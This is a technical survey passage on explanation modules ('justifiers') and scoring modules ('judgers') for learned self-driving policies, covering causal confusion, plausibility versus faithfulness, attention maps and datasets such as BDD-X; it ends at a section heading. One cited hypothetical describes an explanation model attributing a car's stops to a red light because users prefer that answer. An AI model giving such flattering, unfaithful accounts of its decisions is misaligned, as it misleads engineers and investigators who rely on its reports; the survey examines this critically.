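# Justifiers and judgers for learned driving policies

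## Driving policies, justifiers and judgers

A driving policy is the learned function that turns a self-driving car's camera images and vehicle state, such as its speed, into controls or a planned path. Researchers have added two kinds of module to such policies. A justifier states, usually in words, why the policy acted as it did. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) used the word for a text generator joined to a driving network. A judger scores the policy's action, its explanation, or the fit between them. A plausible explanation may satisfy a passenger who asks why the car braked, but an engineer or accident investigator needs the policy's actual reason for braking.

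The need for such modules grew as engineers moved from modular to end-to-end driving systems. In a modular system, separate components handle perception, localization, planning and control, so an engineer can find out, for example, that the planner braked because the perception component detected a red light. An end-to-end system uses one learned function from sensors to controls. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, trace modern self-driving vehicles back to ALVINN, a 1988 system whose neural network followed roads using camera images and a laser range finder. They note that modular systems are easier to debug, but that an error in one component passes to the next and accumulates. End-to-end learning avoids that but loses the readable steps in between.

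### How a policy is learned

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert driver. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats driving as prediction: given what the sensors recorded, output what the driver did. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the training rule as

θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

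where π is the policy, θ its adjustable weights, oᵢ a camera image together with the car's speed, cᵢ a navigation command such as "take the next right", aᵢ the expert's action, and ℓ a penalty for the difference between the two actions. Suppose that in one recorded moment the expert pressed the brake to 0.8 of its range and the policy outputs 0.3. With the absolute difference as the penalty, the error is 0.5, and training adjusts the weights to shrink it. Nothing in the number 0.5 records why the expert braked.

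Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and collects rewards, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) defines the return at time t as the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ of at most 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a 100-point penalty for a collision three steps from now lowers the return by 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. A designer may penalize both collisions and running red lights, but the return adds the two penalties into one number, and a policy that stops avoids both.

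Inspecting the trained network does not recover what the training signal left out. As Kim and colleagues put it, such a network has no explainable states or labels. Its representations are spread over whole sets of activations, so no single number in it need represent "the light is red". The data and the training rule also do not determine what the policy will react to. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in the random seed. One braked less readily and rear-ended other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no threat.

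The usual measure of a planned path, average displacement error (ADE), also doesn't show why the policy chose that path. ADE is the mean distance, in metres, between matching points on the planned path and the path a human driver took. Say the driver's car was 6 metres further on after one second and 9 metres after two, and the policy planned 5 and 6. The gaps are 1 and 3 metres, so the ADE is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 metres. Researchers at the Chinese carmaker XPeng still use the measure, reporting a fall in longitudinal ADE, the error along the direction of travel, from 1.645 to 1.323 for their driving model *XCoT-VLA* (2026). But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) points out that models can reach competitive scores from the car's own motion and the navigation signal, without camera input. A low ADE is therefore weak evidence that a policy used the camera images.

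### One stop, three possible causes

A driving policy stops a car at a junction, behind another car waiting at a red light. At least three different policies could produce this stop: one that reacts to the light, one that reacts to the car ahead, and one that has simply learned to stop at junctions. Their behaviour differs only when the scene changes.

| Scene | Policy reacting to the light | Policy reacting to the car ahead | Policy reacting to the junction |
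|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, red light, stationary car ahead | stops | stops | stops |
| Junction, green light, stationary car ahead | drives on | stops | stops |
| Junction, red light, no car ahead | stops | drives on | stops |
| Open road, no light, stationary car ahead | drives on | stops | drives on |

A justifier that receives only the scene and the action is a function g, and its explanation is g(scene, action). In the top row, the scene and action are the same for all three policies, so g returns the same explanation for each. (If it picks its words partly at random, it draws them from the same distribution.) "The car stopped because the light is red" is then right about one policy and wrong about the other two. A larger language model or a better camera does not help, because the input does not include the fact that distinguishes the policies. Engineers could train a separate justifier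 on each policy's record, and it might pick up the difference, but only if the record includes scenes like those in the lower rows.

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) allows for several causes of one action, and gives "the traffic light is also red" as an example. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) describe almost the same scene in London in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*. They recorded a driving instructor at the wheel, annotated the video, and trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict the car's action from the traffic light, the road users in each lane and the car's next planned move. Their explainer generates a sentence from a decision path in the forest, keeping only the causes with the highest importance scores. For a stop behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, the explainer output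 "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops" ("ego" is the car itself), leaving out the vehicle in front.

That may well have been the instructor's reason, but the importance scores describe the forest that imitates his driving, and the forest never had access to what he reacted to. Twenty licensed drivers then rated a sample of the explanations against the video. Explanations for stops were rated highest, with an average of 14 of the 20 drivers calling them correct. The raters based their judgments on the scene and the action, which are the only inputs to the function g.

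### Causal confusion

Research on causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause, suggests that the third policy in the table is realistic. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with a thought experiment. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but only one network's images include the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. Both reach a low training error. On the road, the network with more information drives worse, because it has learned to brake only when the lamp is on, and the lamp comes on only when the car brakes.

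Their experiments tested the same idea on simpler control tasks by adding the previous action to the input of policies for MountainCar, Hopper and several Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The policies then needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed outright. In Pong, the added symbol lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play. For driving, they reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from the game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out data better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered only 145 units of distance against 269, with about twice the collisions.

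*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis. It attributes the problem to covariate shift driven by feedback, in which the policy's own actions change what it encounters next until it is far from anything in the recordings. It argues that researchers often confuse this with a problem of causality. The dispute affects the choice of remedy, but it matters less here because on both accounts the policy relies on a cue that predicts the expert's action without being a reason for it.

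Codevilla and colleagues measured one such cue in a driving simulator. A recorded car that is standing still, such as one at a red light, is nearly always still standing a moment later, so the policy comes to associate low speed with no throttle. They call this the inertia problem, and they counted the episodes that failed because the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these episodes rose with more training data. This complicates the red-light example further, because a single stop can have one cause at its start and another later, so "because the light is red" might correctly explain why the car braked but not why it is still waiting.

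Newer systems have the same problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes end-to-end models that "drive by inertia", relying on the car's own motion where they should rely on the scene. The junction shortcut in the table comes from *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, a model may learn to slow down at any intersection, even an empty one, and react late to a braking car elsewhere. Tang, Zhou and colleagues derive this failure from a causal diagram of the model, so it is more a prediction than an observation. Oh and Lee observed something close to it in language-based driving models. Masking the object that caused an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as masking an irrelevant one.

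A justifier is especially poorly suited to reporting such cues. People do not brake because a dashboard lamp is on, so they never give the lamp as a reason, and a justifier trained on people's reasons sees no examples of it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. "Because the light is red" is equally plausible for all three policies but faithful for only one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's decision was correct.

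Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it and do better at their task, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Because any explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree rather than judged as yes or no.

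Training justifiers on the data available in this field favours plausible explanations. According to *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), people produce the explanations in driving datasets by rationalizing a vehicle's behaviour, and researchers then train explanation models on them. A justifier that matches such data perfectly has learned to explain the vehicle's behaviour as an onlooker would.

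### Ways of connecting the modules

How much a justifier or judger could guarantee depends on what it receives and on where it sits relative to the decision.

A justifier that uses only the scene and the action produces what Kim and colleagues call a rationalization. At best, it can guarantee that its sentence is true of the scene (the light really is red) and would be a sensible reason for the action. It cannot guarantee faithfulness, as the example of the function g shows.

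An introspective explanation draws on the policy's internal state. For example, the justifier might receive image features only from regions the policy gives weight to. The three policies can then yield different sentences even when they take the same action, because their internal states differ. In the strictest version, a region with zero weight is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the explanation. But a region with high weight may contain both the light and the car, and a justifier trained on human commentary may give the usual reason regardless of the features it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified, and cite attention weights as a case where later work raised doubts. The summary table in *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) rates models that drive and explain jointly in language high on interpretability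 but gives "no" for faithfulness.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and text and produces an action, can generate its reasoning before the action. *XCoT-VLA* outputs two to six short tokens, such as RED_LIGHT_HOLD, and passes them to its path generator. The stated reason can therefore affect the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but this isn't guaranteed. The path generator also has access to the scene, so it could produce the same stop even if the tokens were different. It would have to rely on the reasoning only if it received no other input. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) investigates this kind of disconnect between written reasoning and planned path.

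XPeng's researchers acknowledge that the same motion can have different causes. To choose the labels for those tokens, they give several vision-language models the scene and the logged motion, and keep the reason the models agree on most. The label is therefore a rationalization of the motion, and may not be the driver's actual reason. For the red-light scene, it would probably be RED_LIGHT_HOLD even if the driver had been watching only the bumper in front.

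A concept layer makes the explanation a step in computing the action. The network first computes values for named concepts, such as "red light" or "stationary car ahead", and then computes the action from those values alone. If nothing bypasses the layer, any difference between two actions must come from a difference in the concept values, which is a stronger guarantee than the other designs offer. But a value may not mean what its name suggests. Tang and colleagues list traffic lights and crosswalks among the things that appear together so often that a network may use one to recognize the other. If the "red light" value responds to crosswalks, the network would behave like the junction policy while its explanation attributed the action to a red light.

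A judger scores an action or explanation after it has been produced. If engineers let it veto actions that score below a threshold, it can guarantee that the car never executes them, though the guarantee is only as good as the score. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses a vision-language model to identify which driving rules apply in a scene, then evaluates the driving against them. Its validation was only open-loop, meaning that the scores never fed back into the driving. When judging reasons, a judger that receives only the scene, the action and the sentence has the same information as the twenty drivers in the London study, so it must give all three policies the same mark. To tell them apart, it needs either the policy's internal state or the policy's behaviour in the other rows of the table.

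## The first textual justifier for a driving network, 2018

Kim and colleagues were the first to join a text generator to a driving network. They drew on earlier networks that write reasons for an image label or a game move, and on earlier work that gave a steering network an attention map. An attention map is a set of weights, summing to one, that shows how much the network draws on each region of the image.

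### Reasons for labels and game moves

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to complete sentences such as "This is a western grebe because...". They wanted the sentences to justify the label from visible evidence, which people without technical knowledge could use, rather than describe how the classifier had reached it. Their generator received image features and the classifier's predicted species. It learned partly by imitating people's descriptions of birds and partly from a reward, p(species | sentence), the probability that a separate text classifier gave to the correct species from the sentence alone. The reward favoured details that set a species apart, such as a red eye, over accurate details that did not.

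They also gave the generator wrong labels. When pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole were labelled "painted bunting", a brightly coloured bird, the generated sentences included colours that were not in the pictures. A wrong decision thus changed the evidence given in the explanation.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, added pointing to regions of an image. Their system answers a question about the image or names the activity in it, then computes a second attention map from the image and the answer, and generates a reason from the regions with high weight in that map. They compared both maps with regions that people had marked as evidence. For activities, the explanation map matched the marked regions far better than the answer map did, with a rank correlation of 0.39 against 0.01. Neither map had been trained on the marked regions, but the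 explanation map had learned from people's written reasons. In an earlier version of the work, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), they noted that a model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies.

Such explanations can still be useful. Park and colleagues showed people the right answer, but not the system's, and asked them to guess whether the system had named an activity correctly. Their accuracy rose from 51.5% without an explanation to 80.5% with one. People can infer a wrong answer from a sentence that supports it, whether or not the sentence describes how the system reached that answer.

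In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a network to explain game moves. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. From 225 pairs of actions and remarks, they wrote a grammar that could generate many more, and trained a translation network on its output. The network's input was the game state before the move, the move itself and the state after it. Its sentences matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map, while always choosing the most common rule matched at most 20%. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that these rationalizations need not reflect how the agent really decides. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), gave the generator the same information about the game that the agent needed in order to learn. But the generator did not receive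 the learned values that the agent uses to choose moves, so it was still a version of the function g(scene, action) from the red-light example.

### Causal filtering

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network with an attention map to steer from dashcam video. They did not assume that everything the map highlighted affected the steering. They argue that the attention step has to pass on everything that might matter, so it gives weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers establish that there is no sign.

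Their remedy is causal filtering. They scatter 500 random points over the image, more densely where the attention weight is high, and group them into clusters called blobs. They then black out one blob at a time in the input image and measure how much worse the steering prediction becomes. If blacking out a blob makes no difference, they delete that blob from the attention map. This removed 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another.

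Most of what the raw maps highlighted therefore had no measurable effect on steering. The filter can also remove real causes. If a policy stops for either a red light or a stationary car, and both are present, blacking out one changes nothing because the other is enough to make it stop. Testing blobs one at a time would remove both from the map.

### The controller

The 2018 system has a controller, which is the driving policy, and a justifier. The controller takes dashcam images ten times a second, shrinks them to 90 by 160 pixels and stacks the latest four. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns the stack into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, with 64 numbers for each region. If xᵢ stands for the numbers of region i, the attention step gives the region a weight αᵢ and adds up the results:

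y = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

The weights depend on the image and on the controller's memory of earlier frames. A recurrent network (one that carries such a memory forward) receives y, and further layers output an acceleration â and a change of course ĉ. Training minimizes

Σₜ [ (aₜ − âₜ)² + (cₜ − ĉₜ)² + λ H(αₜ) ]

where a and c are the human driver's acceleration and change of course. H is the entropy of the attention weights, −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ, which is low when a few regions hold most of the weight. For three regions with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.80, and for three equal weights it is 1.10. A larger λ therefore produces sparser maps, with a few bright spots that people can read more easily.

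Sparser maps made the controller less accurate. With λ at 0, its mean error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s². The error rose to 2.33 with λ at 10, to 2.68 at 100 and to 5.02 at 1,000.

The attention map also covers only the image, so it cannot show how much the controller relies on its other inputs, which are the car's speed, course and navigation information. A version that used single frames without these inputs had an acceleration error of 6.87, so the inputs and the additional frames together account for much of the controller's accuracy. Codevilla and colleagues' inertia problem, in which a policy keeps a car still because it is already still, could therefore go unnoticed. The map might be brightest at the red light even when the controller based its decision on the speed reading.

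### The justifier and its alignment

The justifier is a second recurrent network that generates a description and a reason as one sequence, for example "The car slows down" followed by "because it's turning to the right". It can draw on different video frames for each word. It also receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues argue that a module that explains the driving model needs that model's outputs.

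They built three versions, which differ in the image features the justifier receives. In the rationalization version, the justifier computes its own attention map, with no link to the controller's. Under strong alignment there is only one map, and the justifier receives the controller's y directly. Under weak alignment the justifier has its own map, but training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's:

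μ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

Here α is the controller's map, β is the justifier's, and μ sets the strength of the penalty, which is summed over the frames. The sum over regions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Suppose the red-light scene has three regions: the light, the car ahead and the rest of the junction. The controller gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A justifier with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 draws mostly on the car, and its divergence is

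0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.88 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.63

With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.03. Kim and colleagues set μ to 10, so the two penalties are about 6.3 and 0.3, and training pushes the justifier to put more weight on the light.

Weak alignment penalizes the justifier much more for leaving out regions the controller uses than for adding others. The penalty grows without limit as the justifier's weight on a region the controller uses approaches zero. But if the justifier puts half its weight on a fourth region, which the controller ignores, and divides the other half in the controller's proportions, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. The justifier's sentence may end up describing an added region.

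Kim and colleagues trained the controller, then froze it while they trained the justifier, so the alignment penalty could change the explanation but not the driving. If the controller had learned to brake at every junction, alignment might at best have helped the justifier describe this behavior, without changing it.

### BDD-X

To train the justifier on human reasons, Kim and colleagues collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of human driving, more than 77 hours in all, with about 26,000 annotated actions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the videos and imagined themselves as driving instructors. They marked when each action began and ended, and wrote what the driver was doing and, separately, why. One worker wrote that the car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front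 of it is stopping". Later language-based driving models have also trained on BDD-X.

These workers were observers, and the drivers gave no reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' reasons are often rationalizations. They add that no human can say what the controller was "thinking", so there is no true reference for an explanation of it.

Two workers annotated each of 998 videos as a test of how far observers agree. The time intervals they marked for an action overlapped by 0.63 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity of their wording was scored with CIDEr, which counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. Where the intervals overlapped by more than half, the two workers' reasons scored 97.49 against each other, compared with 28.39 for randomly chosen reasons.

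A stricter comparison used 165 clips in which both workers described the action in identical words. Their reasons scored 200.72, while a reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 136.72, about two thirds as much. Observers therefore do respond to the particular scene, but a good part of what they write can be guessed from the action alone. "Traffic", "light" and "red" are the three most frequent content words in the reasons, and a guess that a stopped car has met a red light will often be right. A justifier trained on this data can score fairly well by making such guesses.

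### Results

Kim and colleagues scored the justifier's explanations with CIDEr-D, a variant of the CIDEr score, and also asked people to judge them. Three judges rated each explanation for 250 randomly chosen stretches of video, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

| Version | Justifier's attention map | Best CIDEr-D for reasons | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
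| Rationalization | its own, not tied to the controller's | 61.99 | 64.0% (160 of 250) |
| Strong alignment | the controller's | 66.09 | 62.4% (156 of 250) |
| Weak alignment | its own, penalized for departing from the controller's | 69.52 | 66.0% (165 of 250) |

Both kinds of alignment brought the wording closer to the annotators', but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from alignment itself. The best weakly aligned version used a controller with λ at 100, while Kim and colleagues give the rationalization score only for λ at 0. With λ at 0 for both, weak alignment scores 64.19, which is 2.2 points above rationalization instead of 7.5. The rest of the gain appears only with sparser controller maps, which may well make alignment more useful because a map with a few bright spots gives the justifier more definite guidance. However, the controller's acceleration error is 17% higher with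 λ at 100 than with λ at 0.

The predicted action seems to have helped at least as much as alignment. A video-captioning baseline that had attention over space and time but did not receive the controller's outputs scored 52.74. The rationalization version, which did receive them, scored 9 points more. This comparison is rough because the two networks may differ in other ways. But it fits the annotators' data, in which the action alone predicts much of the reason.

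The versions scored almost the same in the human ratings. Weak alignment and rationalization differ by five explanations out of 250, or two percentage points. At a success rate near 65%, the standard error is about three points, so the difference could easily be chance. Strong alignment came last, although it ties the explanation most closely to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller gives weight to places where there could be a stop sign, and that this confuses the text generator. If so, the strongly aligned justifier was rated lower because it received exactly what the controller was using, including the bushes that Kim and Canny had found in their maps.

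### What agreement with observers measures

All of these scores compare a sentence with what an observer wrote or accepted, so they measure plausibility. The controller learned from the driver's actions and the justifier from the annotators' reasons, and the controller never drove the cars in the videos. If the controller were the junction policy in the red-light example, the justification "because the car is at a junction" would be faithful, but it would score lower than the annotator's "because the light is red".

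*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case. A faulty driving model stops whenever it rains, and a separate explanation model attributes the stops to a red light because it has learned that users prefer that answer. User ratings of the explanations would therefore favor the false one.

Kim and colleagues claim only that tying explanations to the controller's state makes them more plausible to people, which they call "a good sign". The controller probably also gives weight to many of the things people mention. The result is weak evidence for this, because matching the controller's map should not have helped the justifier predict the annotators' reasons if the map had been unrelated to what matters on the road. In one of their examples, the map covers the vehicle in front, and the aligned justifiers produce reasons such as "because the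 car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalization version gives "because it's turning to the right".

This still does not establish that the region named in the sentence determined the action. The controller may give weight to both the light and the car but respond to only one of them. An experimenter has to change something, for example by removing the car from the scene, and check whether the action and the explanation change together, as the counterfactual tests of 2025 and 2026 do.

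### Whether attention is an explanation

Alignment can make an explanation faithful only if the controller's attention map is a faithful account of the decision. Research on language models soon put that assumption in doubt. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers that use attention weights over words. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

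Jain and Wallace found that neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the output is to each word was about 0.37 when a recurrent network encoded the text. They then replaced the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found another set that highlighted "was" and left the output practically unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random moved the output for that review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that a highlighted word cannot be presented as the one responsible for the output.

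Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about correlations but objected to the replaced weights. The part of the network that computes the weights is trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of possibly several explanations, so finding a second one does not make the first false.

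They then trained complete models to reproduce the original outputs with attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by hand. In a further test, they used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial weights. The original weights therefore contained real information about which words matter.

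The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their own adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Both positions rest mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, so they do not settle the matter for other kinds of network. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another experiment, which measured how soon the decision flipped as words were removed. Attention weights combined with gradients predicted the important words better than attention weights alone.

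The same ambiguity can arise in the driving controller. Its 240 attention weights affect the action only through y, which has 64 numbers. Holding y fixed and keeping the sum of the weights at one imposes 65 equations on 240 unknowns, so there are at least 175 independent directions in which the weights could shift, if only slightly, without changing the action. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, since a trained controller would have to produce the shifted map. But the action alone does not determine which map is right, and under weak alignment the justifier learns to match whichever map the controller acquired.

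The driving network probably has one advantage over the text classifiers, because its convolutional encoder mixes only neighbouring parts of an image. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes much of the trouble in the text classifiers, because it mixes information from the whole text into each word before the attention step. With a simpler encoder that handles each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They also allow that carefully designed convolutional networks may behave better.

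In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all the attention weights at the same value. Where the model did about as well as before, they concluded that attention could not explain its outputs because the model did not need it. Kim and Canny had already made a similar comparison for steering. On one dataset, the mean error was 4.15 degrees without attention and between 4.15 and 4.19 with it. On another, attention reduced the error from 1.57 degrees to between 1.18 and 1.25. They presented these figures as evidence that attention does not reduce accuracy. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the first result is also a reason to distrust the attention maps from that dataset. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that ordinary visual attention in ChauffeurNet, another driving network, gave "vague and verbose" maps that did not make the network any more interpretable.

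Causal filtering avoids part of this dispute because it alters the image and measures the output, whatever the attention weights may mean. Kim and colleagues recognized its value for their design, writing that regions that survive the filter must affect the controller, while regions in an unfiltered map may not. They left adding the filter to their justifier for future work and aligned the justifier with the raw maps instead. Kim and Canny had found that more than half of the blobs in maps of this kind were spurious.

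## Limiting what a policy may use and which reasons it may give, 2019 to 2022

In the 2018 system, people's reasons shaped the explanations but not the driving. Over the next few years, researchers trained the policy itself with semantic constraints, which are requirements, stated in human concepts, on what a policy may use, say or do. Some limit the reasons a network may give to a short list. Others tie its attention to whole objects in the image, or require its internal state to represent things such as lanes, cars or the act of yielding.

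### A fixed list of reasons

Xu, Yang and colleagues replaced free-text explanations with a fixed list of reasons in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their network predicts four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, go left, go right) and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "no lane on the right". Going left or right covers both turns and lane changes. Their dataset, BDD-OIA, has 22,924 five-second dashcam clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the actions each scene allowed and the reasons for them. The network receives only the last frame of each clip.

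Several actions can be possible at once, so the labels are vectors of zeros and ones. Suppose the light is red, a car is standing in front, the left lane is free and there is a kerb on the right. The action label is A = (0, 1, 1, 0), because stopping and changing to the left lane are both possible. The explanation label E has 21 entries, of which three are 1: "traffic light" and "obstacle: car" as reasons to stop, and "no lane on the right" as a reason not to go right. E includes no reason for changing to the left lane, because the list has no entry for a free left lane.

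One network learns both labels by minimizing

L = L_A + λ L_E

L_A adds up the errors on the four actions, L_E adds up the errors on the 21 reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count. Each error is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0, where p is the network's probability for that entry. Say the network gives the four actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Then

L_A = −log 0.9 − log 0.8 − log 0.5 − log 0.9 ≈ 1.13

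Say it also gives 0.9 to "traffic light", 0.3 to "obstacle: car", 0.6 to "no lane on the right" and 0.05 to each of the other 18 reasons. Then

L_E = −log 0.9 − log 0.3 − log 0.6 − 18 log 0.95 ≈ 2.74

With λ at 1, the total is 3.87. The largest single error, 1.20, comes from the missed car. Training therefore pushes the network to represent the car in front, even though it already gives stopping a fairly high probability. With λ at 0, only the action labels shape the network.

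Xu and colleagues varied λ and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

| λ | F1 for actions | F1 for "go left" | F1 for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actions only) | 0.675 | 0.419 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.504 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.630 | 0.422 |
| reasons only | – | – | 0.418 |

Learning the reasons improved action prediction. The table has one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, but the action score rises at every step. Learning the actions barely helped the network predict reasons.

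Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the causal content of the reasons. A network that learns "stop" together with "the light is red" does not have to discover the connection by itself. They also note that the gain was largest for going left and right, the actions with the fewest examples, and describe the reasons as a form of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Detailed labels of almost any kind might have that effect. Training a comparison network on 21 facts that have no bearing on the action, such as the colours of parked cars, would help to show whether the gain comes from the causal content or just from the extra labels.

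### Attention tied to objects

A list of reasons restricts the explanations a network can give, but the network may still use any part of the image. *Grounding Human To Vehicle Advice for Self Driving Vehicles* (2019) addressed this problem with advice from people, such as "there is a pedestrian pushing a stroller through the crosswalk". Training aligned the controller's attention with the objects mentioned in the advice, so that it would attend to such objects even without advice. The accompanying dataset has more than 5,600 clips with such advice.

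Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, had the model generate its own advice. Their system writes an observation ("the light is red"), translates it into a command ("the car is stopped"), and passes the command to a controller that plans the next three seconds of driving. They trained it on BDD-X, using the annotators' reasons as observations and their descriptions of the driving as commands. The 2018 justifier explained an action it received from the controller, whereas this system generates the reason before the action. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2021) presented the same approach in a journal article, *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars*.

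The image features come from a segmentation network trained to label each pixel as road, car, sky and so on. A second network outlines individual objects. The encoder averages the features inside each outline and gives every region of the object that average. All regions of a car then have the same features and receive the same attention weight, so the attention map highlights whole objects instead of blurred patches.

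The command affects the controller through a multiplication. If yᵢ stands for the features of region i and u for the encoded command, both lists of 256 numbers, the controller computes

zᵢ = yᵢ ⊙ u

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose one feature has the value 2 at the red light. If "stop" has 1 in that position and "drive forward" has 0.1, the result is 2 under the first command and 0.2 under the second. A command can thus turn features up or down. But if training makes u nearly the same for all commands, the controller will plan from the image alone, and the sentences will have no influence.

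On BDD-X, a model with four simple navigation commands had a median ADE of 2.28 metres. Adding the written observations and commands reduced it to 2.14, and then adding the object-based features reduced it to 1.93. When the controllers also received the car's current speed, the three errors fell to 1.35, 0.81 and 0.65 metres. The speed reading reduced the full model's error by 1.28 metres, far more than the language and the object-based features did together. Neither constraint applies to that reading, so a policy that keeps a car still because it is already still could satisfy both.

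The attention maps did become easier to understand. Kim and Canny's 2017 model attended most to buildings, road and sky, while the new model attended most to road, "ego-vehicle" (the part of the car visible to its own camera) and pedestrian areas. Few people would give the visible part of their own car as a reason for braking. The outlines give attention the shape of recognizable objects, but the controller still learns for itself which objects to attend to.

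Kim and colleagues also tested whether a sentence could change the driving. They moved the trained model to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it failed to stop for red lights in heavy rain and for stop markings on the road. When they supplied the observation themselves, for example "the light is red", the failure rate dropped. This early counterfactual test is evidence that the text can influence the path. However, the advice in these scenarios was true, and telling the model that a red light is green would be more revealing. If the car still stopped, the controller would probably be relying on the image rather than the sentence.

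Kim and colleagues recruited twenty people to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 5. According to the supplemental material, half of them saw only the car's behaviour, while the other half saw it with attention maps and text, and also saw the driving before and after advice. The explanations raised trust slightly, and the demonstration of advice raised it much more. With ten responses per condition, the slight rise could easily be chance. Like the human ratings of 2018, these trust ratings come closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

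### Internal states with fixed meanings

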